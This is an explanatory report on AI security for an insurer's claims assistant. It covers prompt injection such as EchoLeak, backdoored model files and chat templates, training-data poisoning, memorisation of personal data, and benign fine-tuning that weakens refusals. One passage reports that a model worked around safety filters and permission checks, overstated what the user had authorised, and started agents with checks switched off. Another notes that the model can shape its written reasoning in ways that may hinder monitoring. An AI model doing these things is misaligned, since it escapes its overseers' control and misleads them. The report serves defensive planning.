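Least privilege means giving each tool only the powers its task needs. To limit excessive agency, OWASP advises reducing the number of tools, what each one does and what each one may access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In version B, the payment tool should accept only a claim number and an amount, take the bank details from the claim record, work only on claims assigned to the handler and refuse anything above £500. A general tool that could pay any amount to any account would have more power than the task needs. The password for the payment system should stay in the software that runs the tool and out of the model's input, because anything in that input may end up in the model's output.

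This design stops an outsider from sending money to a new account, but a dishonest claimant is already the payee, so a poisoned estimate could still bring them £500 they aren't owed. The design also wouldn't stop the £450 overpayment from a misread excess, which involves no attacker and is under the limit. Narrow tools take longer to build, and handlers have to deal with the exceptions themselves. Designers can also misjudge what a tool can do. The Teams service in EchoLeak was on Microsoft's approved list, presumably because nobody had considered that an outsider could use it as a relay.

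Human approval reduces some of the remaining risk. The software holds each payment until a handler confirms it, which can catch both the dishonest claimant and the misread excess. If the assistant proposes 400 payments a day and each check takes 30 seconds, approval takes three hours and twenty minutes of staff time. Checking only payments above £200 and those that follow a change of bank details might reduce this to 60 checks and half an hour.

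Approval fails when people confirm everything out of habit, and more checks make that more likely. It also fails when the approver sees only what the model wrote. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer concealed the email that shaped it, and an injected instruction could distort a payment summary in the same way. The insurer's own software should therefore build the approval screen from the actual tool call and the claim record, and show which outside documents were in the model's input. The check must also cover every route out of the system. An approval button for payments would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the application loaded an image.

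A model can bypass a badly placed check even when nobody is attacking the system. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started further agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A payment approval step is safer in the payment system, which the model can't reconfigure, than in the software that runs the agent.

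A stronger measure is to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools altogether. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger who emails the insurer can't start a payment, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to start one either.

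The insurer could apply this rule by splitting the work into two calls to the model. The first call, which has no tools, reads the repair estimate and returns only a date, a registration number and a total. Ordinary software checks each value's format. The second call has tools and receives those three values, but not the estimate. A hidden sentence in the estimate can still make the total wrong, but it can't reach the second call as an instruction. This protection disappears if someone later adds a free-text field such as "description of damage", since text from the estimate could then pass through it.

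Separation requires an extra model call and a lot of design work. It also rules out some of what people want from an assistant, such as reading an email and following any instructions in it. The insurer should accept that loss for payments. If a company cannot accept it and the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

### Safety filters and logs

Filters are the easiest control to add, since a company can buy one and place it in front of a finished system. An injection filter scans the input for hidden instructions. A misuse filter checks for dangerous requests or answers, such as help with a cyberattack, and may not catch injection. Simpler software can apply fixed rules to outputs, for example by deleting links and images that point outside the company. The insurer should do this, because a claims assistant has little need to display images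 from external websites.

Good safeguards can make a large difference, as the fall from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 shows. They did less for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where attackers with 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of cases. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Microsoft's filter failed to stop an email that read like office correspondence.

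The main drawback of safeguards is false alarms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can be compared directly because they have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1, which has the stricter misuse filters, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity filters that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the previous version's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. An insurer's questions should set off such filters less often than a programmer's, although questions about arson or poisoning might do so.

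A filter can also change which model answers. When Fable 5's safeguards intervened, Anthropic's system sent the request to the older Opus 4.8. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A company that checks only the main model's injection results may therefore overlook the fallback model, which handles its most suspicious requests.

Without logs, a company may never learn that an attack took place. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning. After an incident, the insurer could search the log for every request that retrieved the poisoned estimate and work out which claims it had affected. The log would need to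 include the retrieved documents, because an answer may not show which document it was based on.

Full logs create another copy of sensitive material that thieves might target. If handlers ask about injuries, the log will contain medical details, so the insurer has to restrict who can read it and delete old entries. The insurer also has to pay someone to review the alerts. The log should record the model's actions as well as any reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the content of its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

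### Versions A and B under the same attack

Version A, as the insurer first planned it, searches only the insurer's own policy documents. Outsiders can't easily add text to them, so an injection would need a dishonest employee, a stolen account or a policy document copied from an unsafe source. The documents contain no customer data, although handlers may type some into their questions. If the assistant displays plain text without images or outside links, an attacker also has no obvious way to send data out. Controlled editing of the document store, permission checks, an output rule and a log are probably enough for this version.

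The risk rises if the insurer adds claimants' emails and estimates to version A's store, even though the model is unchanged and still has no tools. The system now combines private data with untrusted text, so one careless display setting would be enough to allow an attack like EchoLeak. A project team could easily make this change without a security review, because it would think it was only adding documents.

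Version B needs all six controls. Suppose a poisoned estimate gets the model to make as many payments as it can. With a general payment tool, the loss could reach whatever the insurer's bank allows. With the narrow tool and a limit of 20 payments per handler per day, the loss could reach £10,000 a day for each handler affected, and the money would go only to existing claimants. If handlers also approve every payment, the attacker also has to get past a person. The insurer could go further and let version B prepare payments that only a handler can start. This would save less time, but it is the sensible way to begin, since the insurer can relax the rule for small payments once it has learned from its logs how often handlers correct the assistant.

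### The same risks in a fine-tuned model

Everything in this comparison also applies to version C. A fine-tuned model still receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, so a poisoned document reaches it in the same way. Excessive permissions are just as dangerous, and the insurer needs the same checks on retrieval, tools and payments, along with its own filters and logs. Fine-tuning also exposes the model files and training data to attack.

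Fine-tuning can make a model more or less resistant to injection, depending on what the model learns. Reddy and Gujral recommend training on pairs of malicious and harmless inputs so that a model learns to recognise hidden instructions, and David C lists similar training among current approaches. But Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, and David C doesn't expect such training to create a firm boundary between instructions and data.

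Training on ordinary company data, such as the insurer's old letters, has a less certain effect. It can weaken refusals, and it could plausibly also make a model follow its ranking of instructions less reliably, but this is an inference from how models work and needs to be measured directly. Version C might also start out weaker if its base model, like OpenAI's gpt-oss models, follows that ranking less well than some closed models do. Running the same injection tests before and after training would separate the two effects.

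## Checking model files and training data before use

In version C, the insurer downloads a model file and trains it on 20,000 of its own letters. Someone may have altered the file or planted harmful examples among the letters, and the letters contain customers' details that the trained model could later repeat. The insurer should check for these problems before training, because faults are much harder to trace once the file and the letters have been combined into one set of weights.

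Checking a model file matters even for a company that never trains anything. If the company calls a downloaded model "unchanged", it can only mean that it made no changes itself, and someone else may have altered the file before the download. A company that uses a hosted model can't inspect the file and depends on the host to do so.

### Where the model file came from

After a developer publishes a popular open-weight model, other people soon upload many versions that they have compressed to run on smaller servers, merged with other models or trained further. Markovic reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that such changes can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A company that tests only task performance may therefore not notice that the protections are weaker.

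Some people remove the protections on purpose. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that the model-sharing site Hugging Face carries versions of most popular open models that no longer refuse requests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and managed to tamper with every one despite its safeguards.

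The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, which Scovetta announced in October 2026, sorts the risks of open-weight models into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between humans and AI, and bias. For model files, it advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it before testing what it does. According to Markovic, provenance comes first because no amount of testing what a file does can establish what it is.

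The simplest evidence is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and altering a single weight changes the hash. The insurer computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one the developer published. This catches a damaged or swapped file, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash.

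A cryptographic signature deals with that problem. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and the insurer uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches the file. Anyone who alters the file would need the private key to sign it again. The insurer has to get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, or an attacker could replace the key too.

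A valid signature shows who released a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the developer's training data was clean. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record its integrity as an open risk. The insurer can reduce that risk by downloading the model from the developer's official account and comparing the file's hash with one from an independent source.

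Some companies screen models by country instead, usually to exclude Chinese ones. *The model you downloaded*, an article for technology buyers, calls this a weak test. It found no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. A company that checks only a model's country of origin can also still install a poisoned file from a domestic supplier. Because backdoors are hard to find, a lack of public evidence is limited reassurance, but this is equally true for models from other countries.

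### What else the file contains

Several parts of a model download can cause harm. Some older file formats, including those based on Python's pickle system, can contain code that runs as soon as software opens the file. An attacker could use this to take over a server before the model produces any output. The safetensors format avoids this because it holds only the weights and a description of them. The insurer should accept only such formats and refuse packages that need extra code from the download page. If it must use an older file, it should open and convert it on an isolated machine.

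A safe format prevents the file from running code, but the weights may still be harmful. The package also usually includes a chat template, which combines the system prompt and the user's messages into the single text that the model receives. An altered template can change every request even when the weights are unchanged. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of backdoored templates that the company ran with Fujitsu Research of Europe on 18 open models, and calls templates a blind spot in current defences.

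The hash or signature therefore has to cover the whole package, including the template and settings. Compressing the model to fit the insurer's servers changes its hash, so the insurer should verify the original first, do the compression itself and record the new hash. This takes more work than downloading a stranger's compressed copy, but it gives the insurer a record of every change.

### Backdoors that tests can miss

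A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (2026), ProjectDiscovery, a company that sells security products, demonstrates one in a model with 7 billion weights. When the model ran in a coding agent and the trigger appeared, it handed over a project's passwords and keys. The demonstration shows that the risk extends to companies that want a model only for routine work, though it doesn't show how common such models are.

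*BadEngram* (2026), a paper by researchers at Fujitsu and Pillar Security, measures how well a backdoor can stay hidden after an attack on a memory component that some recent models contain. In a small controlled model, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matched inputs without it, and the model kept 99.6% accuracy on ordinary inputs. A tester who ran 10,000 ordinary prompts would see about ten abnormal answers and could easily mistake them for normal errors. The attack was less reliable on two standard collections of harmful requests, where it succeeded 47.8% and 64.0% of the time with the trigger, and 0.9% and 0% without it.

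*BadEngram* left the model's conventional weights unchanged, so a check of those weights alone would have found nothing wrong. A backdoor may also require very few changes to the conventional weights. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers planted one in an AI agent by editing a few neurons. A hash would reveal either kind of change if the company has a trustworthy original to compare it with.

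Scanners can help when no such original exists. Microsoft has built one for open-weight models, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage check for models with LoRA adapters. Adapters should be checked separately because they are small, easy to share and easy to add to a base model that has already passed inspection. Finding a backdoor is a good reason to reject a file, but a clean scan is weaker evidence than a valid signature because it can only rule out the kinds of backdoor the scanner can recognise.

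### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't alter the model file may be able to alter the training data. Data poisoning means planting examples that teach a model something its owner doesn't want, often a backdoor. Researchers used to measure the threat as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large datasets were safer because an attacker would have to plant more examples.

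Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

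The same team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the insurer's model, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The team found the same pattern when it trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so using an outside host did not prevent the attack. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests, and they did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data.

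Later studies found that fine-tuning attacks can work with even fewer poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested an attack that made a model mention a chosen name when it did one particular task. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. The name appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a model that recommends one repair firm in its letters about water damage and behaves normally everywhere else.

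It is less clear how much of this risk a company inherits from the developer of its base model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows pre-training. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a poisoned model with 4 billion weights through three more stages of training. When 0.1% of the pre-training text was poisoned, on 20% of prompts the backdoor still worked at least once in 32 tries. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

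At the lowest of those rates, 0.0005%, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted. So the amount of poison that makes a model produce gibberish may be far too small to plant a lasting attack on an agent. The agent results come from a single training run at each rate, but they are a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every kind of attack. Poison in a company's own fine-tuning data is a more direct concern, because there may be no later training to weaken it.

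Adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name that is no longer in use. When Michael then asked about other subjects, the model answered like a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time. When they repeated the training with 20,000 more examples, in which other users got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

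Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the 600 examples, the name Michael and the bird question always appear together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. The clean examples contain the same question without Michael, so training on both sets links the old style to the name. A company that tests a supplier's batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean data. It has to test a model trained on the final mixture.

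Reading a sample of the data is worthwhile but can easily miss poisoned letters. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 20,000 letters are poisoned and an employee reads 200 at random. The sample has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰) of including at least one poisoned letter, which the employee would still have to recognise. Controlling who can add to the dataset protects the insurer more. The insurer should take letters only from the system that sent them, record who selected and edited them, and store a hash of the approved set to detect later changes.

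Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and could poison it, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of poisoning through the public web. An insurer that trains on its own staff's letters is less exposed than a company that buys its examples. But many letters quote the claimant's email, so part of the text still comes from outsiders. Data written by another model needs a separate check, because it can pass on traits that no reader can see in the text.

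### How a model memorises confidential text

A model can memorise text from its training data. If a letter in the data contains "please call Mrs Okafor on 020 7946 0112", each pass through the data makes the model a little more likely to produce those digits after those words. Eventually they may become the most likely continuation, and anyone who types the start of the sentence can then get the number.

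Researchers measure memorization of training data in two main ways. In an extraction test, they plant strings called canaries in the training data, give the trained model the text that came before each one, and count how many it completes correctly. An invented phone number makes a good canary because a model has only a one in ten billion chance of guessing ten random digits correctly. In a membership test, researchers check whether training examples are more predictable to the model than similar text it has never seen. They usually report the result as the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training example above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

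In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples. Each appeared between one and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion weights, using LoRA and three passes through the data. Gemma-2-2B leaked 46.9% of the strings that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 16.4% and 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost none of the strings that appeared ten times, but 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times.

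In a separate run, the team trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 strings but varied how many copies of each it saw. The model leaked none of the strings at one copy, 36% at five and 98% at 50, which is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the leak. The rates could still be higher than an ordinary company would see, because one of the training tasks was to pick out and repeat personal details, and the attacker had the exact text that came before each string. But the team tried only simple attacks, and a more persistent attacker might recover more.

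Tests on real records gave mixed results. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name plus its first letter. Llama-3.2-1B completed 91 names correctly after training, up from 25 before. But both totals covered only 15 different names, and without the first letter the model completed only one, the same as before training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the total with the first letter fell from 83 before training to 48 after.

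Before fine-tuning, the models had presumably never seen these private reports, so their correct answers were probably lucky guesses at common names. Fine-tuning increased the number of correct answers in some small models but not in the larger one. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it, which seems to contradict Noor and colleagues. The results probably differ because Noor's team repeated the same string in the same sentence, while a patient's name appears in many different sentences. If so, letters that repeat one sentence with the same customer details pose the greatest danger, but a detail that appears only once isn't necessarily safe.

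A company that wants to know what data its model will reveal has to try to extract that data, because membership tests are a poor guide. In Noor and colleagues' wider tests, several models gave membership scores above 0.96. When the team used the same kind of score to predict which strings it could extract, the result was 0.544, little better than chance. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a suitably strict standard for phone numbers, counting a success only if the model reproduces every digit.

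Training on harmless data can also expose something a model memorised earlier. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that training three models, with between 8 billion and 671 billion weights, on facts with no personal details made it easier to extract email addresses they had already memorised. The models' reasoning and refusals stayed largely the same, so the usual tests before release would have missed the change. The study covers only one set of addresses, from the American company Enron. Still, if the insurer trains on letters now and adds reinforcement fine-tuning later, it should repeat its extraction tests after the second stage.

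### Confidential records in weights and in a document store

With retrieval, each customer's record remains a separate item, so the search software can check permissions and the insurer can correct or delete the record. Neither is possible once a record has been trained into a model's weights, because its influence is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, and the model uses the same weights for every user. The insurer can control who uses the model, but not which memorised facts it reveals to each user.

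Version C should therefore be used only by people who are allowed to see everything in its training letters. If injury handlers and motor handlers have different access rights, the insurer could train a separate adapter for each group, though each one would need its own training and testing. Adapters also make it somewhat easier to delete a customer's details. The insurer can discard the adapter, remove the letter that contains the details and train a new adapter from the untouched base model. It also has to delete any merged copies and backups.

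Szep and colleagues tested two ways to remove personal details from a model without retraining it from scratch: unlearning, and training the model to prefer text with those details masked. Both generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently than methods that act during training. But someone has to label the details first, and a lower extraction rate is weaker evidence that the information is gone than deleting a record from a database would be.

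Retrieval can also leak data, and its leaks can be worse than those of memorised records, which may come out only in response to the right words and perhaps with errors. Retrieval puts a record into the model's input word for word, so if the permission check fails, the model can copy it into the answer. *Open-Weight LLM Risks*, an online article on security planning, names permissions and the scope of retrieval as the usual weak points in company incidents. It gives no figures, but the claim fits how these systems work. For example, software that fetches ten passages when two would be enough puts five times as much text at risk from any mistake.

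Deletion from a document store can also be incomplete. The insurer may delete a medical report from its claims system but leave copies in the search index, the logs and last month's backup. An outside host may also keep the text for a time. A prompt injection can make the assistant disclose whatever it has just retrieved.

Document stores can be poisoned too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per targeted question. That is fewer than most poisoning attacks on training data need, although each set affects only one question. The insurer can trace and delete such documents once it finds them, whereas removing a poisoned example's effect from the weights requires retraining. Retrieval is still the better choice for confidential facts that the assistant must look up, and fine-tuning should be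 limited to data the insurer would let every user see.

### Deduplication, redaction and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated text and is the cheapest protection. Hashes find exact copies easily, and other software can find letters that differ in only a few words. The main drawback is that the model trains on fewer examples of common cases. If half of all claims concern burst pipes, strict deduplication may leave too few of those claims in the training data. Deduplication also misses a phone number that appears in 20 otherwise different letters, so the insurer should also limit the number of letters per customer.

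Redaction removes personal details or replaces them with placeholders. Simple pattern-matching software finds most email addresses, phone numbers and policy numbers because they have a regular form. Szep and colleagues concentrated on names because they lack one. To find the personal details in their hospital reports, they combined pattern matching, a language model and manual checks. Redaction takes staff time and can damage the examples. For instance, software that deletes "Rose" without considering capitals and context will also spoil a sentence about water that rose through the floor.

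Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. For each example, the training software works out the adjustment that the example calls for and cuts it down if it exceeds a fixed size, a step known as clipping. It then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set of possible outcomes S,

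P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5, which lets the probability of an outcome differ by a factor of up to 148. That guarantee is loose in theory, but none of the 9,600 extraction attempts in their tests succeeded. The protection also reduced accuracy. The last two columns below give scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

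| Model | Copies at which at least half of the strings leaked: ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 54.1% | 32.4% |

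Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy, but it was unreliable. It delayed the leak in two models, while in Gemma-3-1B it raised the extraction rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. VaultGemma, whose developers used differential privacy in pre-training, leaked 45.8% of the strings at 50 copies after ordinary fine-tuning. Privacy protection in a base model therefore doesn't extend to the data that a company adds later.

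The formal guarantee also covers only one example at a time. If a customer's phone number appears in 50 letters, the exponent for all of them together is 50 times as large, and the guarantee becomes practically meaningless. Noor and colleagues' experimental result of zero at 50 copies is encouraging, but the formal guarantee doesn't ensure it. Szep and colleagues also found that training with differential privacy was unstable, with results that varied widely between runs. For a company with ordinary letters, deduplication and redaction should come first. Differential privacy is worth its drawbacks mainly when the company can't remove the sensitive details because the model has to learn from them.

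### The insurer's 20,000 letters

Version C needs to learn the tone and structure of a good letter, not who the customers were, so most of the decisions are straightforward.

| What the letters contain | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|
| Names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, bank details, policy and claim numbers | Replace with placeholders, which ordinary software fills in after the model has written the draft |
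| Names and direct numbers of staff | Replace with placeholders |
| Medical details | Keep only what the letter's wording needs, such as "your wrist injury" |
| Suspicions of fraud, legal advice, the most the insurer would pay to settle | Remove the whole letter |
| Policy limits, excesses and prices | Replace with placeholders and retrieve the current figures |
| Quoted emails from claimants | Delete, because they contain personal details and text from outsiders |
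| Standard letters with only the name changed | Keep a few of each |
| Letters that the insurer later had to correct | Remove, or train on the corrected version |

A letter can identify a person even after the software has replaced the name and address, for example if it describes a fire at the only fish restaurant in a small town. Pattern matching won't find such cases, so staff should look for letters about unusual events and leave them out of the training data.

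Suppose the insurer removes 600 letters about fraud or legal advice, 3,400 near-copies and 1,000 with known mistakes, leaving 15,000. If each contains eight personal details, the software has 120,000 to find, and finding 99% of them would still leave 1,200 in the training data. The insurer should therefore check the software's output with a second method, such as a language model on its own servers.

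Staff could then read 400 of the cleaned letters at random, which would take 20 hours at three minutes each. If they find no personal details, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of the letters, or roughly 110 of the 15,000, still contain any. That may be acceptable if only injury handlers will use the model and they are already allowed to see the files, but it would not be for an assistant that customers use directly.

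The insurer can also plant invented phone numbers in a test copy of the letters, some once and some 20 times, train a trial model on that copy, and try to extract the numbers. If the trial model repeats numbers that appeared only once, redaction has to be nearly perfect before the insurer trains the final model. The original letters should stay in the claims system under their existing access rules, so that the training team works only with the cleaned copy.

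## How fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals

Even if the insurer removes every poisoned or confidential letter, training on the rest can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of harmful requests that received answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

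### A test of 138 fine-tuned models

In a much larger test, Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, November 2026). Alpaca and Dolly contain instructions with answers on general subjects, and Code-Alpaca contains instructions with answers on programming. The other two each contain a single kind of task, with school mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA.

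The team trained every model on every dataset with LoRA, using 1,600 examples each time. It ran each combination with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), which produced 120 models. Full fine-tuning of two of the eight models on the three instruction sets produced another 18. Each model then answered 288 harmful requests, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer gave the help requested. A second judge, from another developer, agreed with about 99% of these verdicts for the LoRA models and 93% for the others.

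In 84 of the 138 models, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the LoRA models.

| Model | Before training | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% |
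| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

General instruction data weakened refusals more often than task data such as MedQA and GSM8K. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 24 LoRA models trained on it, Dolly in 21 and Code-Alpaca in 18. MedQA did so in none. GSM8K did so in three, all versions of OLMo-2-13B, so a company can't assume that mathematics data is safe for every model. All six versions of Gemma-3-12B trained on task data even complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model.

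The choice of base model can matter as much as the decision to fine-tune. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, more than any fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B did.

Chance also has a large effect. LoRA runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended with rates of compliance with harmful requests about 5 percentage points apart, but the gap reached 26 points. After training on Code-Alpaca, three versions of Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. A good result from one run may not carry over to another on the same data, so a company has to test the exact model it will use.

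Using less data gives limited protection, because much of the weakening happens early in training. In 22 LoRA runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, Cao and colleagues found a median rise in harmful compliance of 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400 and 22 after all 1,600.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Full fine-tuning on the instruction sets raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests to between 53.5% and 84.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and to between 40.6% and 70.8% for Qwen3-8B.

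LoRA's advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca for five passes through the data. Their harmful requests differed from those Cao and colleagues used, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%.

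| Training | Harmful compliance | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |

The training settings were evidently harsh, since full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples erased nearly all of the model's general knowledge. A company would notice that and discard the model. But it might well release the LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples, which lost only three points of general knowledge while its harmful compliance rose sevenfold. The insurer plans to use LoRA on 15,000 letters, so results with 100 examples offer it little reassurance. The outcome also depends on the model. Harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% after LoRA training on the same 5,000 examples.

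### What changes inside the model

Weaker refusals could mean that a model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Alternatively, the distinction could still be there but have less influence on the answer. Both would produce the same refusal rate, so Cao and colleagues looked inside the models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The method worked like this:

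1. The chat template adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. As the model processes the request and these extra tokens, it computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, at each one.
2. The researchers recorded the original model's internal states for 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then trained probes to tell the two groups apart.
3. They did this at two places: the last token of the request, where the model has the whole request in its input, and the last token of the template, where it computes the first token of its answer.
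4. They applied the same probes, without retraining them, to each fine-tuned model and measured how well the two groups still separated.

The measure of separation, d′, is the difference between the average harmful and average harmless scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Dividing a fine-tuned model's d′ by the original model's shows how much of the separation remains, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

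| Where the probe reads | Models whose harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

These are medians, but the result at the end of the request held for every model. Even in the version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, a probe could identify those requests as harmful. The signal shrank only at the last token before the answer, where the scores for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless requests, which did not change.

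A request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 just before the answer in the original Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After Alpaca training, the request scored 0.52 and the model complied. After GSM8K training, it scored 1.01 and the model refused.

Across all 138 models, too, larger increases in harmful compliance went with less remaining separation before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the requests it complied with were generally those whose scores had moved furthest.

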